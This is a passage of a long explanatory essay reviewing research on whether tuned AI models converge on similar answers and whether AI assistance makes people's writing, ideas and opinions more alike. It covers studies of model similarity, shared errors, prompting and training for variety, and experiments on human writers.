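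Some of this loss was an improvement, because some of the original variety came from wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured variety among correct answers alone. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 38% of the loss on one programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions. The tuned models' stories became much more alike, yet a model acting as judge chose them over the untuned model's stories more than 97% of the time. The stories' vocabulary also became more varied while their meaning became less so, so a reader who looks only at the wording could miss the narrowing.

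Models do not always give a narrower range of answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some combinations of model and dataset produce answers that vary more than the human or other target text. The same fine-tuning method can increase or reduce variety, depending on where the model starts.

### Whether different companies' models converge

Tuning can make a model repeat itself more, but it makes different models more alike only if they already favour the same answers. Suppose a second model starts with the career advice in reverse proportions, with unpaid leave at 50% and saving first at 20%. Before tuning, the two models give the same advice 29% of the time. If tuning cubes the shares in both, they agree only 11% of the time, because each gives its own favourite answer more often.

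Different AI models often give similar answers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), an article on AI and legal judgement, points to the models' overlapping collections of web text, their shared training task of predicting the next token, and their similar tuning procedures. Developers can also train a model on text from other developers' models. The fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3, for instance, included text written by OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models, among others.

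The best-known evidence of convergence comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They built a dataset, Infinity-Chat, from about 26,000 questions that people had asked a chatbot and that had no single right answer. They gave 100 of these questions to more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail, with 50 answers from each model to each question. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a question was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, scored 0.81. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching".

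For one prompt, the 25 models wrote 1,250 metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute this description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models and had another model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, and some answers offered several metaphors. Of the answers the original researchers shared from 43 models, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. So there was one dominant idea and many rare ones, such as a thief or a glacier. This is hardly less uniform than two clusters, but it means the models can produce other ideas when the prompt encourages them.

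Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is to the baseline. Sensible answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so they will look similar even if they express different ideas. For reference, Jiang and colleagues reported similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated questions, though they cautioned that this was only a guide to the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting intended to increase variety. The models' answers are therefore more alike than the shared question can explain, but by much less than the comparison with unrelated questions suggests.

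Neither study shows how varied people's answers to the same prompts would be. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human writers might also give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to measure this with a small online survey, but dropped it because they suspected that AI had written most of the replies.

### A direct comparison with people

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026) compared 22 models with 102 people on three standard creativity tests. In one test, participants listed unusual uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of trousers. In another, they were given a starting word and wrote a chain of up to 20 words, each time adding the next word that came to mind. In the third, they named ten nouns as unrelated to one another as possible.

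The models' answers were individually at least as original as the people's, but much more alike as a group. This was still true when Wenger and Kenett compared only one model from each of seven families, so the result did not depend on counting near-copies such as five versions of Meta's Llama. The tests also ask for bare lists, so a shared prose style is less likely to explain the similarity. The researchers recruited the people online, and some may have secretly used AI despite the checks. That would probably have made the people's answers more alike and the measured gap smaller than the true one.

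The results give critics good evidence that switching assistants restores less variety than asking another person would. But the tests give higher scores to unusual answers, and on many questions, such as the nurse's about her pension, two good models ought to agree.

### Shared mistakes

Two models may agree because both are right, so their agreement is easier to interpret when both are wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set of results, from 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

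Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. In one unexplained case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Random choice is a weak baseline for shared errors, much as unrelated prompts are for similarity. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people fall for the same ones too. The most accurate models may also share errors because the questions they still miss are misleading or have incorrect answer keys. These explanations would account for the pattern without shared training. Even then, a second assistant's agreement would be no more reassuring to the nurse, because both assistants could still have made the same plausible mistake.

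Training can also reinforce shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others and found that it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have made the same error. Developers increasingly use models to rate answers in preference tuning, so a model could be rewarded for an error that its rater shares.

### Tests on models from 2026

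The models in the original *Artificial Hivemind* study are now old, and researchers disagree about what has happened since. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared only models from different companies released around the same time, and measured distance as 1 minus similarity. On the unusual-uses test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the Infinity-Chat questions, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers call the analysis preliminary, and they collected only one answer per prompt from each model.

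In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 25 measures of similarity, covering content, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. They followed five families of open models with a release in each year from 2024 to 2026. Like Patel's group, they found that the embedding distance between different models fell, here by 10%. But when they matched answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6%. The gap between models changed significantly on 21 measures, and on 14 of those the models became less alike. Individual models also became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed. Each family seems to have moved closer to its own usual responses, as the two models with reversed career advice did.

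Qiu and colleagues asked eight people to rate pairs of answers to help decide which measure to trust. Sentence matching correlated more strongly with the raters' judgements of meaning (0.61) than embeddings did (0.42). That weakens the claim that models are growing more alike, although the largest increases in difference were in how models open and close their replies. Two assistants that sign off differently can still give the same reasons for staying in a job. The researchers summarise the pattern across 18 current models as saying "similar things in different words". They used small and lightweight models to keep costs down, so the largest commercial systems might behave differently.

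Models also share habits when they choose between options. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), every model tested converged on an item labelled "Recommended". Most also favoured option C when the options differed only by letter. The tasks were artificial, but a shopper who asked several assistants to pick from the same page might get the seller's recommendation from all of them.

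### Asking for more varied answers

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers and the probability of each, for example five jokes about coffee. This can produce something closer to the spread of jokes the model learnt before tuning, whereas asking for one joke tends to produce the one the model is most likely to give.

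One test used the story opening "Without a goodbye". Asked directly, the model wrote three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's email announcing a move to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song. Across poems, stories and jokes, diversity scores rose to 1.6 to 2.1 times their usual level, with little or no loss of quality in larger models. After preference tuning, Tülu 3 kept about 67% of the untuned model's variety with this method, compared with 24% with direct requests. Much of the variety that tuning appears to remove is therefore still in the model.

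Asking for several answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. Human raters scored how different pairs of jokes were, from 1 to 4. Jokes requested one at a time averaged 1.83, those requested in a plain list 2.93, and those from verbalized sampling, which also asks for probabilities, 3.01. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all possible answers. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o's first 100 answers covered about 93% of the correct ones when it was asked plainly, and 87% when it was also asked for probabilities. Asking for probabilities slightly helped a small Llama model.

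Schaeffer and colleagues tested newer models with five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and fewer answers could be classified. The researchers did not test whether the metaphors were good.

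Prompts seem to do less to reduce the similarity between models. In Wenger and Kenett's creativity tests, telling models to be more creative slightly increased the differences between them, but people's answers were still more varied. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of prompts meant to steer models away from obvious ideas, found that the prompts made individual ideas more novel, but that different models' ideas stayed within a common range and leaned heavily towards digital technology. A user who wants something outside that range may not know what to ask for. Jiang and colleagues add that prompts and settings leave the work to users, so they also want changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that companies could build better prompts into their products, so that users wouldn't have to do anything.

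### Training for variety

Developers can also reward variety directly. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) presents a method called DARLING, which rewards a model for answers that are good and differ from its other answers to the same prompt. The researchers compared it with a standard method that rewards only quality, using four sets of competition mathematics problems. With DARLING, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 1.9 percentage points more of the problems on its first attempt and 10.2 points more at least once in 128 attempts. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the gains were 3.5 and 7.6 points.

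These results show that variety need not reduce quality. But a program can check the answer to a competition problem, and a model with more strategies has more chances to find it. Career advice can't be checked this way, so the reward would depend on raters, who may prefer familiar answers. Other methods change what the model learns from. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which selects high-quality but rare answers for preference tuning, and Spectrum Tuning, which trains on many valid answers to the same request.

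*Pluralistic alignment* is the broader aim of making models reflect the range of people's values instead of an average. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three versions. A model could present the full range of reasonable answers to each user, adopt a particular perspective on request, or vary its answers so that, over many conversations, they match the proportions of views in a population.

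Standard reward models are poorly suited to questions with more than one good answer. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers, and found that reward models predicted the average rating less well where people disagreed or thought the answers about equally good. A reward model may therefore score one of two equally popular answers higher, and tuning an assistant on those scores will magnify the difference.

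Asking a model to speak for a group can also make its answers less varied. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested models on up to 193 survey questions. With no instructions about identity, one model gave the same answer every time to 10 of them. It did this for 17 when told to answer as a liberal. OpinionGPT, which uses separate modules for different groups, did this for only 6 questions as a liberal and none as a man or a woman. Varied answers can still be in the wrong proportions. The study also checked whether answers to different questions were correlated as they are in real people. A model could match the share of people who support lower taxes and the share who want more public spending, yet misjudge how many want both.

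### Whether added variety matches human variety

A higher diversity score shows only that answers differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues compared models with people more directly, using records of real conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. Models played the person being asked. The amounts they agreed to give were closer to the real spread of donations with verbalized sampling than with direct prompting. With verbalized sampling, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model trained on the human conversations, though GPT-4.1's replies were still harder to read than people's.

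Another of their tests compared models' answers with text instead of with people. When asked directly to name a US state, models kept answering California or Texas. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities that Claude Sonnet 4 gave for the 50 states closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text. The method recovered the variety in what people write about, so anything missing from the text would also be missing from the answers.

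Models can also describe a range of answers more easily than they can produce it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines models that can describe the mix of answers they should give over many conversations but do not give that mix. In one of the study's corrective prompts, a model is told that it answered with the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. An assistant may therefore list five sensible paths when asked for five, but give the same one to almost everyone who asks for only one.

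An assistant whose answers matched the population perfectly could still give individuals unsuitable advice. If 20% of people in secure jobs ought to try unpaid leave, the assistant could recommend it to a random 20% of the hundred job-holders. The group's decisions would look properly varied, but the nurse might be advised to take leave and lose two years of pension contributions, while the boat restorer was told to stay in his job.

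## Whether AI makes people's writing and ideas more alike

Similar advice from assistants does not necessarily make people's work similar, because a writer may rework a suggestion, argue with it or ignore it. Researchers study the effect by comparing what people produce with and without AI. The results depend partly on how the researchers measure similarity.

### How researchers measure similarity

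Most studies use embedding models. To compare two texts, researchers treat each text's list of numbers as an arrow and calculate the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

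Suppose three sea stories each had a list of only two numbers: (4, 3), (3, 4) and (5, 0). The first two stories have a similarity score of 24/25, or 0.96. The first and third score 0.80, the second and third score 0.60, and the average for the group is 0.79. If the third writer follows an assistant's suggestion and her story's list changes to (4, 3), the average rises to 0.97. Real lists can contain thousands of numbers, and no single number has a simple meaning.

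Some researchers compare each text with the average of all the others. This gives higher scores than comparing texts in pairs, because the quirks of individual texts cancel out in the average. If every pair in a large group scores 0.5, each text scores about 0.71 against the average. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same embedding model and the same kind of comparison.

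The measure can also give low scores to words that mean the same thing. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) reports that "emphasize" and its direct Dutch translation, "beklemtonen", score only 0.47, while "emphasize" and the Dutch verb for "to finish" score 0.65. Longer texts give the model more information, but a single score mixes what a text is about with how the author wrote it. The score also doesn't show which group changed when two groups become more alike.

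The average similarity between texts can barely change even when rare ideas disappear, which is the loss many critics fear most. If a group of 100 texts includes two very strange ones, only 197 of the 4,950 possible pairs contain either of them. If both became ordinary, and the similarity in those pairs rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the group's average would rise by about 0.01.

### Story writers with and without AI ideas

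Many later studies follow the pattern of the experiment in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). The researchers recruited people in the United Kingdom online and asked each to write an eight-sentence story for readers aged about 15 to 24. Writers were randomly assigned a topic (an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet) and a level of help. One group worked alone, one could click a button for a three-sentence story idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, and one could ask for up to five ideas. Writers could not paste the ideas into their stories or change the prompt that produced them. Of the 100 people who could have one idea, 82 asked for it, and 93 of the 98 who could have up to five asked for at least one. The researchers analysed 293 stories, after excluding three unaided writers who admitted using AI.

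Another 600 people each rated stories, usually six, on nine-point scales before learning whether the writers had received help. Novelty combined ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. Usefulness covered how well it suited its readers and whether it could become a published book.

| Change compared with unaided writers | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Rated novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
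| Rated usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The gains went mainly to people with less talent for this kind of work. Before writing, everyone took a test that Wenger and Kenett also used, in which people name ten unrelated words. Among low scorers, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, which brought their stories level with those of the high scorers. The high scorers gained almost nothing. This supports the defenders' claim that assistants help people with less ability the most.

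The rises in similarity were less than one point each, but the unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so the rises amount to 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. The aided stories were also about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers anchored on what they had read. Having more ideas to choose from raised the ratings further, and there is no sign in the similarity estimates that it reduced variety further.

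Access to AI ideas was randomly assigned, so it must have caused both the better ratings and the greater similarity. The experiment can't show whether the ideas had to come from AI, since no group received ideas from a person. If a hundred writers had all taken advice from the same novelist, their stories might have been even more alike. The fixed prompt also prevented writers from asking for something unusual or telling the model about their own lives. Doshi and Hauser expect that freer use would improve stories more than their design allowed, but it could either increase or reduce variety.

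Another story-writing experiment suggests that people may draw less on their own experience when AI does more of the work. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, participants wrote without AI on the first day and with it on the second, under three arrangements that varied how much of the creative work the AI did. Each story combined more genres as the AI did more, rising from an average of 3.45 without AI to 4.07 in the arrangement where it did the most. But the stories also relied less on personal experience, which differs from writer to writer, and more on popular genres such as fantasy, crime and science fiction. A language model sorted the stories into genres, though sorting by a second model from another developer produced broadly the same pattern.

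### How large the effect is across experiments

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI. They found a small but statistically significant rise in similarity. It held up when they varied the analysis, and a tendency to publish only positive findings did not explain it. The conference version of their review, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at d = 0.334.

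The number d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores follow bell curves, a d of 0.334 means that a randomly chosen AI-assisted result would resemble the rest of its group more than a randomly chosen unaided result resembles its own about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. Someone who read a few stories written with AI and a few written without it could easily miss the difference.

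The effect was stronger when the task limited what the ideas could be about than when almost any answer would do. This may be because a narrow subject has only a few obvious answers and the model offers those first. Whether to leave a secure job is also a fairly narrow question, so the effect on the hundred job-holders may be closer to the one seen in the limited tasks, though none of these studies tested personal decisions.

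de Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas may stay more alike after they stop using AI. That would be a more serious result than the main one. A person who copies a suggestion today can write something different tomorrow, but a person whose own ideas have shifted may not know that there is anything to correct. The researchers say only that the effect "may persist", and the finding needs longer studies.

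An earlier review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), estimated a much larger effect on the variety of ideas, at g = −0.86, where g is d corrected for small samples and the minus sign means less variety. On the bell-curve assumption, that would raise the 59% to about 73%. But only four of the review's 28 studies measured variety. Their six results differed widely, and plausible values for the average ranged from −1.33 to −0.40.

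The average included only six results, so each counted for about a sixth of it. Removing the most extreme one reduced the estimate to −0.66. One of the four studies also fits poorly because, judging by its title, it compared short stories by people with stories by language models. Holzner and colleagues did not count it among the studies of collaboration when they assessed creativity. Models' own stories vary less than those of people who use a model for help, so such a comparison would exaggerate the effect. Two more of the six results came from Doshi and Hauser's experiment. The figure from 61 results is a better guide to the effect of AI help, although it is also an average over quite different tasks.

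Holzner and colleagues had more evidence on quality. Across 21 results, people using AI scored higher on creativity, as measured by judges or tests, than people without it (g = 0.27). Non-specialists gained most, and the estimates for academics and business people were close to zero. So AI typically makes an individual's work slightly more creative and a group's work slightly less varied.

### Autocomplete for Indian and American writers

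People in these experiments asked for ideas, but many people now encounter AI without asking, when an email program or word processor offers to finish their sentence. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested such suggestions with 60 people from India and 58 from the United States, all lifelong residents of their own country.

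Every participant wrote four short pieces in English, each at least 50 words long: one each on a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group had an autocomplete tool. Whenever the writer paused for a tenth of a second, the tool requested a continuation of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o and showed it in grey. Writers could press a key to accept it or keep typing. They accepted only 12.3% of the suggestions, but these made up about half of the text in the Indian essays and 42% in the American ones.

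The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without the tool and 0.54 with it. Essays also became more alike within each country. To find out which group had moved, the researchers compared essays by Indians who used the tool with essays by Americans who didn't, and then did the reverse. Similarity rose in both cases, with an effect of 0.22 when only the Indians used it and 0.12 when only the Americans did. Each group moved towards the other, but the Indians moved further.

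The researchers also trained a simple program to guess a writer's country from an essay. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on essays written without AI to 83.5% on those written with it. On the leave request, which mentions no food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for about 55% of the AI-assisted emails, so the program lost most of its ability to tell the two groups apart. Better grammar does not explain the change, because the tool reduced grammatical errors by similar amounts in both groups.

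The essays about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, show the loss more clearly than the scores. One participant who wrote without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family, setting off firecrackers and lighting the house with earthen lamps. Another, who used AI, wrote about "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", new clothes and gifts. The second account also mentions lamps and fireworks, and nothing in it is false, but much of it could also describe Christmas. In the essays about food, one participant without AI wrote about biryani prepared in the style of Malabar, with nutmeg in the recipe and date chutney on the side. Another, using AI, praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

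There is less evidence that the tool changed what people chose to write about. Its first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and sushi appeared in three essays that Indians wrote with AI and in none that they wrote without it. Its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas was similar with AI (13.9%) and without it (12.5%). They mostly ignored the first suggestion and wrote about the festival they had in mind, though some of their wording came from the AI.

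The experiment was small, and its main statistical test makes the result look more certain than it is. The test treated 6,960 comparisons between essays as independent, but the essays all came from the same 118 people, and each one appeared in dozens of comparisons. Participants also earned two dollars for the whole task, so they had little reason to spend time improving on a suggestion. Someone writing to a friend about Diwali might take more trouble. The email to the boss is more realistic, since many people write such messages quickly and would welcome help. With the tool, Indian participants finished 35% faster and Americans 30% faster.

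### What happens when AI rewrites a finished text

People also ask assistants to improve text they have written themselves. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) examines this practice and covers more than 880,000 texts. Sourati also led the review that sets out most of the critics' argument, and this study supplies some of the measurements the review lacked.

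In one part, the team took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT's release. They asked three models, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, to polish the texts, using neutral requests such as to make the writing clearer or more fluent. They scored every text for writing complexity and calculated the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Across the study's datasets and models, rewriting cut the variance by 21% to 50%.

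The meaning of each text changed much less. In 87% of cases, the similarity between an original and its rewrite was above 0.95. In one example, the rewrite made the sentences smoother but kept the events the same, so a captive whose leather bindings creak against a wooden chair became one whose leather straps squeak against it.

This study compared each text with its own rewrite and found that a model asked to polish a story usually leaves the plot alone. It did not test whether different authors' ideas become more alike. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the model supplied an idea before the writer had one, and the stories became more alike in content. Together, the two studies suggest that AI has more influence on people's ideas when they use it before forming their own. A nurse who writes her own resignation letter and asks for corrections will probably keep her reasons, but if she asks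 the assistant to draft it, some of the reasons may come from the assistant.

Heavier use of AI may also change the meaning of what people write. *AI is changing the style and substance of human writing, study finds*, a blog post, quotes an NBC News report on research by Google and several universities. In that research, people who relied heavily on language models gave answers that differed in meaning from those of people who used them partly or not at all. This does not establish that the heavy users' answers resembled one another.

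Sourati's team also tested how much a text reveals about its author. Psychologists and companies use computer models to infer personality, age or political views from writing. These models were on average six percentage points less accurate after AI rewriting, according to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Rewriting weakened the links between pronouns and extraversion and between words about the future and age. Other links remained, including the one between negative emotion words and neuroticism.

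The researchers treat this as a loss because doctors might miss signs of depression in a patient's writing. But it would also make profiling people without their consent harder for employers and advertisers, which some writers would welcome. Accuracy fell by only a few points, so polished texts still reveal a good deal about the people who wrote them.

### Whether published writing has become more alike

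Sourati and colleagues studied writing outside the laboratory, using 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles from the American site Patch, and 80,238 abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers. All three collections began in January 2018. The Patch data ended in November 2023 and the others in November 2024. For each month, the team calculated the variance of writing complexity and used a detection program to estimate the share of texts that AI had written.

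Variance fell in all three collections after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the earlier trends differed. In the research abstracts, it had been falling since the start of the data, and the decline became nearly three times as steep after the release. The Reddit stories showed no clear trend before the release and a steady decline afterwards. In the Patch articles, variance had been rising slightly, dropped sharply at the release and then declined further, though this later decline was only just statistically significant.

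Juzek looked for words that AI overuses in 34 languages. For each language, he took up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021, cut them in half and asked GPT-4.1-mini to complete them. He then compared its endings with the real ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs with this meaning were among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, including Turkish, Finnish and Chinese.

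He then counted each language's 20 most AI-favoured words in news from before and after ChatGPT's release. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. On average, their frequency rose by 15.1%, while that of comparison words, which the model used about as often as people did, fell by 4.5%. The favoured words rose by 25.5% in English, 70.8% in German and 88.9% in Romanian, but fell by between 22% and 33% in Japanese, Korean and Persian. Juzek could not check whether the mix of news sites had changed from year to year, which might explain some of the largest rises and falls.

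A rise in certain words is weaker evidence of homogenisation than a fall in variance. Journalists' writing has become more alike if they all now write "emphasize" where they used to choose among "stress", "insist" and "point out", but it has barely changed if they still use the whole range and "emphasize" is only slightly more common. Juzek counted the favoured words but not the ones they might have replaced. He also cautions that languages as a whole are not necessarily growing more similar because the same concepts have become popular in dozens of them.

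### The topics that scientists study

AI could also narrow the subjects that people work on. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; accepted by *Nature*) examined 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. A language model used titles and abstracts to identify 310,957 papers (0.75%) that used AI in the research.

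Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Those early in their careers led a project 1.37 years sooner on average. Some of this gap may exist because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner, although it remained in comparisons of people with similar early careers.

To measure the range of topics, the team converted each paper into a list of 768 numbers, drew equal-sized random batches of papers that used AI and papers that didn't, and calculated each batch's spread, roughly its diameter. The spread was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI, and it was smaller in all six sciences and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. Scientists who followed up papers that used AI also engaged with one another 22% less.

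Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics, but they compared two sets of papers, which does not show that science as a whole covers a narrower range than it used to. Fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, and the rest could be as varied as ever. The overall range would shrink if scientists gave up unusual topics to do research that uses AI, but the comparison cannot establish that they did.

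The cause also differs from the one in the story experiments. Most of these papers used older tools, such as programs that classify images or sort measurements, and no assistant was suggesting what to study. The researchers found that AI work concentrated on topics with plentiful data, while a topic's popularity or funding made almost no difference. A biologist who studies a rarely seen deep-sea worm, for example, has too few labelled images to train such a program. This fits Messeri and Crockett's worry that scientists will prefer questions that suit their tools. Results from the most recent years, which include language models, show the same pattern so far, but Hao and colleagues call them preliminary.

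### Whether AI caused the changes in published writing

The experiments randomly assigned who used AI, so they show that it can make people's work more alike. The studies of published writing show that some writing became more alike, or moved towards AI's vocabulary, after November 2022. But before-and-after comparisons cannot rule out other causes from the same period, such as a change in who posts stories on Reddit or in a news company's templates.

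The research abstracts had been converging for almost five years before ChatGPT, so something else must have started the trend. In ten languages with records from 2012, Juzek found that many AI-favoured words may already have been rising slowly, with a much sharper increase after 2022. Both patterns fit the idea that AI speeds up existing trends. A model that learns from what people write, and whose raters prefer a familiar style, would tend to favour words that are already becoming more common.

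People took up ChatGPT gradually, so its effects should have grown gradually too. The Reddit stories and research abstracts fit this pattern, but the sudden drop in the Patch articles does not. It is hard to see how enough local reporters could have changed their habits within weeks of the release, and a change in the site's own practices seems at least as likely an explanation.

Sourati's team also used a Granger causality test, which measures whether past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past values can do. The share of AI-written texts helped predict later variance for Reddit and the research abstracts, but not significantly for Patch. Despite its name, the test does not establish causation, because a third factor could move first one series and then the other. The Reddit result is also fragile because it relied on looking back 20 months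 in a series that ended only two years after ChatGPT's release.

A stronger study would follow writers who gained access to AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their writing, such as their employers buying it in different years. If each group's writing converged soon after the group gained access, the timing would be unlikely to be a coincidence. For now, the evidence that AI makes published writing more alike comes from experiments in which AI use reduces variety and from large collections of text in which variety fell as AI use spread. Together, these make some effect probable, but they do not show how much of the fall AI caused.

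Writers who avoid words associated with AI make its effect harder to measure. Once "delve" became known as a sign of ChatGPT, writers had a reason to remove it. Juzek cites research that found the most conspicuous AI words declined in scientific papers after they drew public attention, while less noticed ones kept rising. A researcher who tracked only the famous words would conclude that AI's influence was fading. Detection programs have a similar weakness, since they may classify a heavily edited AI draft as entirely human-written.

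### Whether cultures resist uniformity

Nature's *Bland new world* (September 2026) reported researchers' concern that AI is making culture and thought more uniform. 刘's *AI与人* (2026), an account of that article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a study of more than 400,000 scientific papers, which found that after ChatGPT's release authors published more and their papers became more alike in content and style. The account also gives a more hopeful view from Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento.

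Acerbi notes that during globalisation the number of languages has fallen, but new cultures have kept appearing on a smaller scale. 刘 adds that cultures are resilient because people want to be distinctive, and that they want this more when they fear readers will mistake their writing for a machine's. Some people now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI for this reason.

Short experiments give people little chance to act on this wish. The writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment never saw one another's stories, so they could not notice the similarities and try something else. Published authors can read one another's work, and they risk losing readers if their own is too similar. A magazine editor who receives thirty stories with the same twist will probably want the thirty-first to be different. If enough people respond this way, the convergence measured in hour-long experiments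 could partly reverse over several years.

However, people can only react against what they notice. A writer can easily delete "delve" after reading that it sounds like ChatGPT. It is harder for a participant in Agarwal's experiment to notice that an essay about Diwali leaves out the goddess, because every sentence in it is true. Distinctiveness also matters more to novelists and columnists, who compete to be different, than to most people writing an email to ask for leave. The program that guessed writers' countries lost the most accuracy on those emails.

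The comparison with globalisation is also only partly reassuring. New music and slang can flourish while languages die out, but these new forms do not replace what the last speakers of a language knew. Even if AI does not end cultural variety, what survives could come mainly from people with the time and confidence to depart from its suggestions. Writers who depend on the tool most, such as the Indian participants who took half their text from it, could lose more of what makes their writing distinct.

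## Whether AI makes people's opinions and reasoning more alike

The writing studies show that AI can make texts more alike. To conclude that people also think more alike, critics need evidence of what people believe and how they reason when they are not using the assistant.

### Four things that could converge

Researchers can measure convergence in wording by comparing texts. Opinions would have converged if people who used an assistant gave less varied answers to a question than a similar group who had none.

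*Considerations* are the reasons that come to mind. A researcher could ask the hundred job-holders to write down, without help, every reason they can think of for leaving or staying, and then count the different reasons. The group might still divide evenly between leaving and staying even if everyone now mentions savings and nobody mentions a calling.

*Methods of reasoning* are the ways people get from those considerations to a conclusion. To study them, researchers need tasks that people approach differently. For example, Sourati and colleagues cite research showing that Menominee children, who are Native American, often group animals by ecological relationships such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. If both groups sorted by biological category after a year of using assistants, and similar children without assistants still differed,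 that would be good evidence of convergence in reasoning.

### What the critics claim about perspective and reasoning

The claims in Sourati and colleagues' review have very different kinds of support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Models express a narrower range of views than people do | Tests of models |
| An assistant that argues for one side changes its users' opinions | Experiments on people |
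| Assistants lead people to remember and mention the same things | Experiments on people remembering together, extended to AI by analogy |
| Step-by-step explanation discourages intuitive reasoning | Tests of models, extended to people by conjecture |
| People who don't use AI feel pressure to conform to those who do | Conjecture |

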